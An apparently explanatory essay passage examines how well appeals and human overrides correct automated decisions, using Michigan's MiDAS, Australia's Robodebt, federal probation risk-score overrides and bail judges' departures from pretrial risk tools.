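Overturn rates can be misleading when people appeal at different rates. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 19.6% of denials for certain ambulance journeys in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment such as power wheelchairs and artificial limbs, but won 63.9% of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed about 5% of those ambulance denials and only about 1% of the equipment denials, even though the equipment appeals succeeded more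 often.

Medicare Advantage insurers show little sign of having used successful appeals to improve their first decisions. They overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024, and the share of requests they denied rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024. From 2026, insurers must publish the shares of requests they approve, deny, and approve after appeal. A bill in Congress would also penalize insurers whose denials are overturned too often. That might make them more careful, but they could also avoid the penalty by rejecting more appeals.

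### Appeals against online platforms

Online platforms use software to moderate enormous numbers of posts, and the European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to appeal. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must normally give the user reasons, and the user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't leave it entirely to software.

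Article 20 also allows some appeals against decisions that wrongly favor a user. If somebody reports a post as illegal and the platform leaves it up, that person can complain. When a lender approves a bad loan, there is no equivalent person to complain. But an appeal against leaving a post up still depends on somebody seeing the post and caring enough to report it.

Platforms have to publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, but these figures don't show what share of mistakes appeals correct. A platform that removed 10 million posts, received 500,000 complaints and restored 150,000 posts would have an overturn rate of 30% and would have restored 1.5% of what it removed. Assuming every reversal was right, appeals would have corrected 75% of the mistakes if 2% of the removals were mistaken, but 7.5% if 20% were. The act also requires platforms to report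 indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, which would help narrow this range if the platform measured accuracy on a random sample of removals.

Even a quick reversal can come too late. An announcement of a protest is useless the day after the protest, and a small business loses sales while its account is suspended. A successful complaint also may not help anyone else. If software removes the same video from a thousand accounts and one user complains successfully, Article 20 requires the platform to reverse its decision against that user, but the other 999 may have to complain themselves.

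### Michigan checked the cases nobody appealed

None of these examples shows how many unappealed decisions were wrong. Michigan found out after the scandal over its MiDAS software. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used MiDAS to compare records from employers and claimants and accuse people of unemployment fraud, often without any human involvement. The state had laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

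The error rates of 85% for the computer alone and 44% with an investigator come from a later review of 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In total, the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period. Even if every one of those appeals had overturned a false finding, they would have corrected at most about 10% of the false findings.

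People accused of fraud who didn't appeal seem to have been nearly as likely to have a good case as those who did. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, which means the accusation failed in roughly 92% of them. It also failed in 85% of the computer-only cases that nobody appealed. The comparison is rough because the two figures don't cover the same set of cases.

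Many of them may not have known they needed to act. Undark reports that MiDAS sent its questionnaires to an electronic mailbox on the benefits website, which people may have had no reason to check, and gave them 10 days to respond. The auditor also found that the agency's notices in 2014 were inadequate, so people couldn't appeal in time.

The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher error rate of 93% for the computer-only cases, when the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The 85% figure is better to use because it comes from the completed review.

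Even the 85% figure needs care, because a reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. They didn't deserve a fraud penalty, though some may still have had to repay the benefit.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives a more detailed breakdown from partway through the agency's review of the cases with some staff involvement. By then the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. In 72% of the reversals, it had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Someone who worked all of April and lost the job in May would appear to have worked in June.

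The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. The agency then reversed the findings that relied on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers often failed to do. Some of the people it cleared could therefore have been guilty. The practice also helps explain why involving an investigator didn't prevent more of the errors, since an investigator who applies the same bad rule as the computer will often reach the same wrong answer.

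In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. This kind of review takes little effort, and the agency could have done it before accusing anyone.

Michigan eventually corrected similar cases together, without waiting for each person to complain as an appeals process does. But it took pressure from Sander Levin, a member of Congress who requested the original inquiry, and from claimants who sued the state. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 and finished its review in August 2017, so some people who had never asked for a correction waited almost four years to get one.

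### Robodebt: hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaging, and it affected far more people. The government used tax records to look for people who had underreported their earnings while receiving benefits. Software divided the income an employer had reported evenly among the fortnights in the reported period, then compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a student earned 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, but her employer reported a full year's employment. The software would treat her as earning $500 every fortnight and conclude that she had claimed too much while she was out of work.

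Before Robodebt, officials reviewed the most suspicious discrepancies by hand and often asked the person and the employer for more information. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the averaged figure. The government department demanded repayment and added a 10% fee if the person didn't respond or if it didn't accept their explanation. The law didn't allow the department to use averages this way, except as a last resort in very rare circumstances.

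People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body with the power to make a fresh decision. Kyrou, a Federal Court judge, cites the findings of a Royal Commission, a major public inquiry, that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it. About four in five of these decisions therefore went against the department's method, which suggests that the tribunal did its job fairly well.

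But hardly anyone reached the tribunal. The government repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. That is nearly 900 people repaid for every tribunal ruling against averaging. Others may have won earlier, when the department reviewed its own decision, so the ratio may exaggerate how rarely people got a correction. Still, individual appeals can't have corrected more than a small fraction of the debts if the government had to repay so many people afterward.

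The tribunal's reasoning could have helped everyone else with the same problem. In March 2017, a tribunal member, Professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his decision, but the department kept averaging and didn't tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. It justified this by saying that some tribunal members had accepted the method.

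The department could do this partly because the tribunal held these hearings in private and didn't publish the results. In May 2018, someone recommended against challenging another ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The scheme ended in June 2020, more than three years after Carney's decision.

An organization in this position can lose most of its appeals and still gain money overall, because it gives up money only in the few cases that people contest and keeps it in all the others. Accepting each defeat quietly may even cost less than winning, since a public hearing could end the whole scheme.

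The formula for appeals counts only one corrected case per successful appeal, but an institution can correct many more by looking for other cases with the same mistake. In the lender example, if each of the 800 successful appeals led the lender to find and correct four more cases, appeals would put right 4,000 errors, or 40% of the total instead of 8%, without any more people appealing.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that officials bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior staff, and that the tribunal's replacement publish them, so that the government would learn from them. The law that created the new tribunal requires it to publish rulings with significant legal conclusions and to report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou is confident that these and other changes would stop another Robodebt.

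That confidence may be a little too high. In August 2024, a ruling by the old tribunal cast doubt on another method of assigning people's earnings to fortnights. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), the Department of Social Services announced that October that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law instead of the tribunal's. The department did this openly, which is much better than hiding the rulings, but publishing a ruling doesn't force an agency to apply it to people who never appealed.

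### What people lose while they wait

The formula counts a decision as corrected even if the correction takes years. Michigan began taking money from people's wages and tax refunds once the 30-day appeal period had passed, Undark reports. The software also decided cases going back as far as 2007, for which people may no longer have had payslips, according to Government Technology.

Northern Express describes a Michigan claimant who needed a year and a half to clear herself of fraud and didn't learn the details of the accusation until the end. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and the software treated the mismatch as fraud. A human could probably have resolved this in one phone call.

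Partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, Michigan owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases, often because it had never collected the penalty. By the end of the whole review, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2021, however, Bridge Michigan quoted a woman who said the state was still taking money from her even though it had cleared her of fraud. It had also intercepted her $614 tax refund in 2017.

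Robodebt worked on a similar timetable. People still on benefits had 28 days after a debt notice to agree to a repayment plan, and after that the department automatically withheld part of their payments, according to the extracts from Self Employed Australia. In the 11 months to May 2024, the median tribunal case involving Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, took 16 weeks, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. At that speed, someone who appealed on the day the notice arrived would have had 12 weeks of reduced payments before a typical ruling, unless the department agreed to pause the deductions.

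Some of the harm could not be repaired. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. It found that these deaths may have led to internal reviews of individual cases, but not to a review of the scheme as a whole.

A simple way to reduce the harm is to stop collecting money while an appeal is pending. The Royal Commission recommended this for disputed debts, unless the law expressly allows collection. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also agreed to keep delaying collection during fraud appeals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). Pausing collection makes it much safer to rely on appeals for people who appeal, but if 90% of wronged people never do, it doesn't help that 90%.

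Compensation can take even longer. In June 2026, a court approved another $475 million for about 125,000 Robodebt claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). By then, 11 years after the scheme began, a program meant to save the government money had cost it more than $2.4 billion.

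## When probation officers override a risk score, do they correct it?

A probation officer who can override a risk score doesn't have to wait for a complaint, unlike the tribunals that heard appeals in Michigan and Australia. The officer usually also meets the person being scored, so if human judgment reliably corrects risk tools, it should do so here.

The largest studies come from the US federal courts, where probation officers supervise people after prison or instead of it. The officers decide how closely to watch someone, but not whether to jail them.

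### How a score becomes a level of supervision

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to score each person on 15 factors that cover criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks, and attitudes. Totals range from 0 to 18. A total of 0 to 5 means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high.

Suppose Ray comes out of prison after a drug conviction and scores 5, which the tool rates as low risk. His officer thinks his addiction is worse than the score reflects. The officer can request a discretionary override to supervise Ray at a higher level. The officer has to justify the request in writing, and a supervisor has to approve it.

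A policy override also needs a supervisor's approval, but it is based on one of four categories already named in the courts' policy: people convicted of sex offenses, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. The policy allows overrides in both directions and says they should be relatively rare.

### Nearly every override went up

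*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. (Thomas Cohen, the lead author, isn't the Cohen who argued for appeals against medical algorithms.) Officers overrode the score for 27,480 of them, or 10.6%. Slightly more than half of the overrides were required by policy, mostly for sex offenses, and the other 13,228 were discretionary.

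About 99% of the overrides raised the person's risk level. The tool rated roughly 22,000 people as high risk, and officers lowered the level of 33 of them. They moved 17,001 others up to high risk. Overrides affected about one person in ten, but they account for more than 40% of the people officers supervised as high risk.

Officers moved 47% of the low-risk people whose level they changed straight to high. Most of these jumps came from the sex offense policy, which sent about 90% of the low scorers it covered to the top level. Three-quarters of the low scorers who received a discretionary override moved up only one level.

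The false positives here are people whom officers watch closely without need. Officers could have reduced their number only by moving people to a lower risk level, which they hardly ever did. Upward overrides could still have been right if officers were catching dangerous people whom the tool had missed.

### Did the new levels predict arrests?

The researchers checked who had a new arrest within 24 months of the assessment. The table covers only people whose scores officers overrode, grouped first by the risk level based on their score and then by the level the officer chose.

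| Risk level | All overrides, by score | All overrides, by officer's level | Discretionary, by score | Discretionary, by officer's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 21.7% |

The scores separated people well, with moderate scorers having new arrests four times as often as low scorers. The high row is an exception, but it contains only the 33 people whom officers moved down from that level. The officers' levels separated people much less, and those they rated high risk had new arrests exactly as often as those they rated moderate.

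Among people with overrides, the AUC also fell, from 0.67 for the original levels to 0.56 for the officers' levels, where 0.5 is chance. For sex offense policy overrides it fell from 0.66 to 0.51, so the new levels were almost useless for telling these people apart. For discretionary overrides it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

These figures are weaker evidence against the overrides than they seem. The AUC depends only on ranking, so it is 0.5 for any group that officers put on a single level, however dangerous the group is. If officers found 100 low scorers who were all actually high risk and moved every one of them to the top level, each override would be right, but the AUC within the group would still fall to 0.5. The sex offense policy put 93% of the people it covered on the high level, so an AUC near 0.5 was almost guaranteed.

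A better test is whether the people officers moved up were any riskier than people with similar scores whom officers left alone.

### Were the people who moved up really riskier?

*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) makes this comparison for 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. The 2020 study's period includes those years, so the two studies aren't independent. The table shows the share of people rearrested within 12 months.

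| Level by score | No override | Moved to low/moderate | Moved to moderate | Moved to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | | | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | | | |

Low scorers whom officers treated as high risk had new arrests about as often as other low scorers, and about one-eighth as often as people who scored high. If officers had been spotting danger that the score missed, the low scorers they treated as high risk would have had new arrests more often than the other low scorers.

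The pattern is much the same for violent offenses, which include rape and sexual assault. This matters because officers may have been thinking of serious crimes rather than arrests in general. Among people with low scores, 0.6% of those without an override were arrested for a violent offense, as were 0.6% of those whom officers moved to high risk.

One objection is that the closer supervision worked. Ray may have been heading for another arrest, which his officer prevented by visiting more often. Officers did pay more attention to the low scorers they had moved to high, averaging 3.1 contacts a month, including calls to employers and relatives, compared with 1.1 for low scorers without an override.

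Cohen and colleagues' answer to this objection in the 2020 paper doesn't work. They point out that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures cover the same 27,480 people and the same arrests, sorted differently, so they have to match. If supervision had cut the rate from 30% to 15%, both would still be 15%.

They also report that people with overrides had about 60% lower odds of a new arrest than matched people without them. This doesn't settle the question either, because the calculation holds the final level of supervision constant. It effectively compares Ray, a low scorer whom an officer moved to high supervision, with people whose scores put them there. Ray should do better in that comparison even if supervision has no effect.

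The 2016 figures are more useful. If the low scorers supervised at the high level were truly high risk, supervision must have cut their arrest rate from about 32% to about 4%. But people who scored high got 3.3 contacts a month, slightly more than those low scorers, and 32% of them still had new arrests. It is hard to see how a similar amount of supervision could have worked so much better for the low scorers.

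A smaller effect is harder to rule out. Officers might have picked low scorers with a true risk of 6%, and supervision might have lowered it to 4%. Treatment could also have helped, since the probation office paid for treatment for 55% of low scorers with an override and 10% of those without an override. Still, the benefit would have to cancel out the extra risk almost exactly in all six comparisons, which would be quite a coincidence. An agency could test this by approving a random half of the overrides its officers request.

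In March 2020, the federal courts let officers give lighter supervision to some people at the bottom of the low/moderate range. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Low/Moderate Risk Policy Change White Paper* (2023) concludes that this did not endanger the public. But the pandemic disrupted supervision for everyone at the same time, and the difference in treatment was small. In-person contacts in 2021 rose by 4% for this group and by 8% to 9% for most others. The result therefore adds only weak evidence that extra contact does little for people with low scores.

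### Policy overrides did worse than discretionary ones

The sex offense policy applied to a whole category of people, so officers who followed it weren't necessarily predicting what any individual would do. In 2016 the courts' guidance recommended starting people convicted of sex offenses at the highest level while the officer investigated, and moving them down later if they turned out not to be dangerous. The researchers recorded the level at the initial assessment, so some of the overrides they counted were temporary precautions. Scoring those as forecasts is a little unfair to the officers.

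The discretionary overrides are the better test of individual judgment. A rough estimate from the regressions in the 2020 paper is that, among matched people without an override, about 7% of low scorers, 17% of low/moderate scorers and 27% of moderate scorers had a new arrest within 24 months. Among people with a discretionary override, the rates were 7.4%, 20.6% and 29.3%. Officers may have noticed a real difference in risk, but it was at most a few percentage points, while a move from low/moderate to moderate implies a difference of about ten. The same calculation shows no extra risk for people overridden under the sex offense policy.

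The officers' written reasons help explain why their overrides added so little. Of the discretionary overrides that the researchers could classify, 25% cited substance abuse, 14% mental health, 12% noncompliance, and 12% a violent history or tendency. More than half of the stated reasons concerned things the PCRA already measures. When Ray's officer raises his risk level because of his drug problem, the officer is counting a problem that the score already includes.

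Double counting isn't always a mistake. A tool that assigns a few points for drug use can't distinguish a bad year from a twenty-year addiction, and an officer might reasonably think it gives the worst cases too little weight. But if officers were generally right about this, their discretionary overrides would have identified people whose risk was much higher than their scores implied.

Other reasons were unrelated to risk. About 9% of the classified overrides cited location monitoring, such as an electronic tag, which makes more work for the officer whether or not the person is dangerous. Some officers seem to have used the risk level to record how much time a case would take.

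Supervisors had to approve all of these overrides. The studies don't count the requests supervisors rejected, so the approval rule may have stopped some worse overrides, and it may also have stopped officers from lowering people's risk levels. But requiring a reason and a supervisor's approval did not prevent officers from citing factors the tool had already counted.

All the federal results warrant caution because the researchers were close to the tool. Cohen and Lowenkamp worked for the office that runs the system, and Lowenkamp helped develop the PCRA. But researchers with no connection to it have found similar patterns elsewhere.

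### Canada and Ohio

Ontario uses a different tool, a version of the Level of Service Inventory, which also lets staff change the risk level. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covers 40,539 people there. Staff overrode the risk level in 15.4% of cases, raising it in 94.1% of those. The adjusted levels generally predicted new offenses less well than the originals. How often staff overrode the level also varied with the person's gender, race and offense.

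*Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) covered 597 young people in Quebec assessed with the youth version of the tool. Staff overrode the score in 32.5% of cases, about three times the federal rate. They raised the risk level in 30.3% of all cases and lowered it for only a dozen or so young people, so about 93% of the overrides were upward. The overrides did not improve the predictions.

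Sex offenses also stand out in Canada, where *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that overrides reduced the tool's accuracy most for people convicted of these crimes, because staff raised their risk levels too far. Staff also relied on characteristics unrelated to risk. The tool predicted new sexual offenses with an AUC of 0.74, so its scores didn't clearly need correcting.

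The evidence from Ohio is weaker. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) found that young people's original risk levels predicted reoffending better than the adjusted ones. But according to Cohen and colleagues' summary, staff had changed the level in only 7% of cases, and the difference was not statistically significant.

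None of these studies found that overrides made a tool more accurate, but most share the limits of the federal AUC figures. The comparison also favors the tools, because researchers design and test them to predict reoffending and then judge the staff by the same measure, even if the staff were trying to do something else.

### Why officers move people up

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial services in the United States, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers, whose job differs from that of the federal probation officers, score people awaiting trial and recommend that a judge release or detain them. They too can override a risk tool, and they were candid about why they do.

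Some officers overrode the tool because they feared blame. One would recommend against bail for anyone charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, in case the person committed another rape and people held the pretrial office responsible. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," the officer explained. Another never recommended bail for people accused of child sex offenses because of how it would look, while acknowledging that these defendants usually had no criminal record. One agency printed a disclaimer on its reports saying that the recommendations came from the tool, not the staff.

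These incentives push officers toward raising risk levels. If Ray's officer leaves him at low risk and he robs someone, the decision is on file under the officer's name. If the officer raises his level and he stays out of trouble, nobody will call that a mistake, and it may even look like good supervision.

Other officers had a different idea of what the tool was for. Several thought that people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home, where they might overdose. The tool predicts new arrests and missed court dates, not overdoses, so an officer could accept its prediction and still override its recommendation. In *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of the records of 15,744 adults in Quebec, Frechette and Lussier (2023) similarly suggest that staff override a tool when they see a gap between the risk it predicts and what it takes to manage the person.

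The best defense of the officers is that they may raise a person's risk level to get him drug treatment. If Ray's officer did this, Ray's later arrest record is a poor test of the decision. But Ray then also gets more visits and a high-risk label, neither of which he needed in order to see a counselor. An agency could offer the treatment without changing the risk level.

We can't tell from Riley's interviews how common each motive is, and she found that similar concerns could lead officers to opposite recommendations. One officer might want to detain somebody with a drug problem while another recommends release with counseling. Fear of blame could plausibly explain why overrides so consistently go upward, but none of these studies measured it in the federal system.

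### The rare overrides that went down

Hardly anyone would appeal to get a higher risk level, so a reviewer on appeal would mostly decide whether to lower it. Downward overrides are therefore the closer analogy to appeals, but there are very few of them to study.

As an example of when a downward override makes sense, Orton and colleagues describe a woman who scores as high risk but is physically incapacitated. The tool has no question about incapacity, but anyone who met her would see it at once.

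The few federal cases are encouraging. In the 2016 data, officers moved 62 people from low/moderate to low, and 6.5% of them had a new arrest within a year. That is closer to the 4.0% for low scorers than to the 10.9% for people who stayed at low/moderate. Officers also moved 20 people from moderate to low/moderate, and 10% of them had a new arrest, close to the 10.9% for others at that level. But only four people in the first group and two in the second were arrested, so Cohen and colleagues rightly advise caution.

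Even if the pattern is real, it might not hold on a larger scale. An officer who expects blame for every lenient mistake will probably lower someone's risk level only when the case is very clear. A reviewer who had to decide hundreds of appeals would face many less clear cases and might do worse.

In a Canadian study of 3,646 people on probation or released from custody, Guay and Parent (2018) found that officers lowered risk levels more often than they raised them. Staff used only 237 overrides, 144 downward and 93 upward. So officers don't always tend to override upward, and the direction may depend on an agency's rules or culture. According to CIRICS, a research center in Quebec, upward and downward overrides in this study produced different results. But Cohen and colleagues report that overrides as a whole made predictions worse here too, lowering the AUC for the people who received them.

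### What the federal courts changed

The federal system has since dropped the practice that most reduced the accuracy of the predictions. By 2020, research had shown that the PCRA could predict general and violent reoffending among people convicted of sex offenses, and that many of them were rearrested less often than other people on supervision. The courts changed their policy to require officers to complete a thorough background investigation before assigning these people a level.

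The courts also revised the tool in 2017, adding an assessment of violence and sorting people into five color-coded categories. The accuracy figures for overrides all come from the earlier version, and overrides might be more or less accurate today. *Building a Risk Tool for Persons Placed on Federal Post-Conviction Supervision* (2023) describes work on a separate tool for people convicted of offenses involving child sexual exploitation material. One concern was that some of them had committed abuse that never appeared on any record. If so, arrest figures understate the risk, and officers had better grounds for caution with this group than the AUC suggests.

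Officers can still override the revised tool. Cohen and colleagues considered whether the courts should ban overrides and decided against it, but they wanted officers to use them sparingly. Developers of such tools have suggested limiting overrides to 10%, or even 2% to 3%, of assessments. The federal rate was already close to 10%. A limit would reduce the number of overrides but not their tendency to raise the risk level.

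They worried most that officers would get around a ban by adjusting the scores instead. Riley found something similar in Virginia, where state guidelines say staff should override no more than 15% of recommendations. Some officers avoided the limit by writing comments to the court without recording a formal override. When a defendant was close to the cutoff, one officer would change the answers about employment or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers. Researchers can compare formal overrides with later arrests because they are recorded, but an altered answer looks like part of the score.

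## When judges override a recommendation, do they correct it?

The people in the probation studies stayed in the community whether an officer raised or lowered their risk level, so researchers could count their later arrests. Judges' overrides are harder to check because a judge can jail someone before trial, and researchers then can't see whether that person would have been arrested if released.

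Suppose police arrest Luis for burglary. A risk tool recommends releasing him until his trial, but the judge suspects he won't show up and sets bail he can't afford. Luis spends four months in jail and guards bring him to every hearing, so nobody will ever find out whether he would have come on his own.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome the tool tries to predict, and researchers know it only for the people judges selected for release.

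If 10% of released people with the same score as Luis missed court, his own chance of missing it may have been different, because the judge may have jailed him for something the tool had no field for, such as a one-way plane ticket in his bag. Using their outcomes to fill in his assumes that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is what the researchers want to find out.

Whether judges appear to do better or worse than a risk tool can depend on how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released, which is unknown. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city. They found that 98% of the judges did worse than the city's risk tool if all the detained defendants would have behaved well, but none did if all of them would have misbehaved.

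### Comparing a judge with a tool that releases as many people

The city's tool gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest arrest score and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Judges could override a recommendation for any reason, but the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

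A judge can disagree with a tool about how many people to release or about which people. A judge who releases almost everyone will usually release more risky people, however good she is at spotting them. To separate the two disagreements, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If Judge Kim releases 80% of her defendants, they compare her with a tool that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If 16% of the people she releases commit misconduct, and 13% of the people the tool would release would have done so, her choice of people raised the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points.

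The 13% is hard to measure because judges jailed some of those low scorers. The researchers estimated it from how the court assigned cases. Judges rotated through a court that ran around the clock, so assignment between two judges on comparable shifts was nearly random, and both saw similar defendants.

Suppose one judge releases 80% of the low scorers she sees, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. A line through those two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if all low scorers were released, including the ones in jail. Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the data points for all 62 judges, at a series of score cutoffs.

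The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the most lenient judge, where there is no data to check it. The line didn't have to be extended far, because many judges released nearly all the low scorers. The researchers also tried stopping the line at the most lenient judge and allowing for the best and worst cases beyond that, which barely changed the main result.

### Most judges chose worse than the tool

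In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges detained 12% of the people the tool would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations. Because the tool recommended release much more often than detention, there were about ten overrides toward detention and eight toward release per 100 cases. That split is far more balanced than the one for federal probation officers.

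On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the tool at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better.

An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by overriding recommendations at random. The margin of error is wide, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 42%, which would still be alarming.

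About 15.9% of the defendants the judges released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if the judges had released everyone. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate of misconduct but raised the total. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, which led to about 13 cases of misconduct. Releasing all 100 would have led to nearly 15, so jailing the other 17 people prevented one or two cases.

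The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. This makes it less likely that the judges had good reasons for their overrides that the misconduct rate misses, such as accepting more missed court dates in order to prevent violence.

Luck doesn't explain most of the difference in how judges performed relative to the tool. A judge who did one point worse than the tool in the first half of her cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half, on average. But most judges had too few cases for the researchers to say confidently which ones beat the tool. A court that wanted only its best judges to override recommendations would have the same difficulty identifying them.

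### What the better judges did with extra information

To see what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. They set a low bar for the better group, which included every judge with more than about a one in ten chance of matching or beating the tool. Judges in that group lowered misconduct by 1.5 points on average, while the others raised it by 3.5.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores, and for people with similar criminal records. The difference seems to be in how they used information the tool did not have.

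To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's own inputs. The model in effect applied the judges' usual habits with perfect consistency. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so they generally had a good reason when they departed from habit. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs and would have made fewer mistakes by following their habits mechanically.

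The weaker judges may have given the wrong weight to facts in the written report they received. They were more likely to detain people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though both of these facts did predict misconduct.

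At the same risk score, the weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set monetary bail. Defendants given monetary bail are released only if they can pay, and the report included nothing about their finances. If a judge sets bail at $5,000 because Luis seems risky, whether he is released may depend on his savings rather than on how dangerous he is.

The better judges more often set conditions for particular problems. They were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, 7 points more likely to forbid contact with people such as the victim, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

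The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic news. After police arrested someone on pretrial release and accused them of a homicide, rape or similar crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate didn't fall. The judge on duty had usually played no part in releasing that person, and the arrest revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. Across all the judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants.

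These judges usually decided from the written report, before they heard from the defendant, the defense lawyer or the prosecutor. The video hearings generally lasted under five minutes. So the study tests what a judge can add by reading a form, and it may understate what a reviewer could do after listening to somebody. On appeal, a person could bring up drug treatment, mental illness or ability to pay. But the weaker judges also had extra information, and it made their decisions worse, so more of it wouldn't necessarily have helped them.

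Experience, a law degree and political party didn't predict which judges would do well. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

### The Dane County trial

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, makes human judgment look better. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people on their age, criminal history and current charge. A second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or grant a "signature bond", which releases the person without a deposit. The judge saw the scores and recommendation in only a random half of hearings.

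In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,891 of these cases. They could calculate the tool's recommendation even when the judge never saw it.

| Outcome | Judge didn't see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge more lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
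| Judge harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when they hadn't seen it and about 25% when they had. So most apparent overrides are decisions the judges would have made anyway. Recommendations can have a larger effect in marginal cases. In Kentucky, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions in such cases by 30% to 40%, according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

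Randomization deals with part of the selective labels problem. Suppose 750 of every 1,000 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows the true number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves of the trial. If judges with the advice grant signature bonds to 620 of these people, and judges without it grant them to 600, then 20 people avoid a needless cash bail because of the advice. The difference would still be 20 if the true number were 800.

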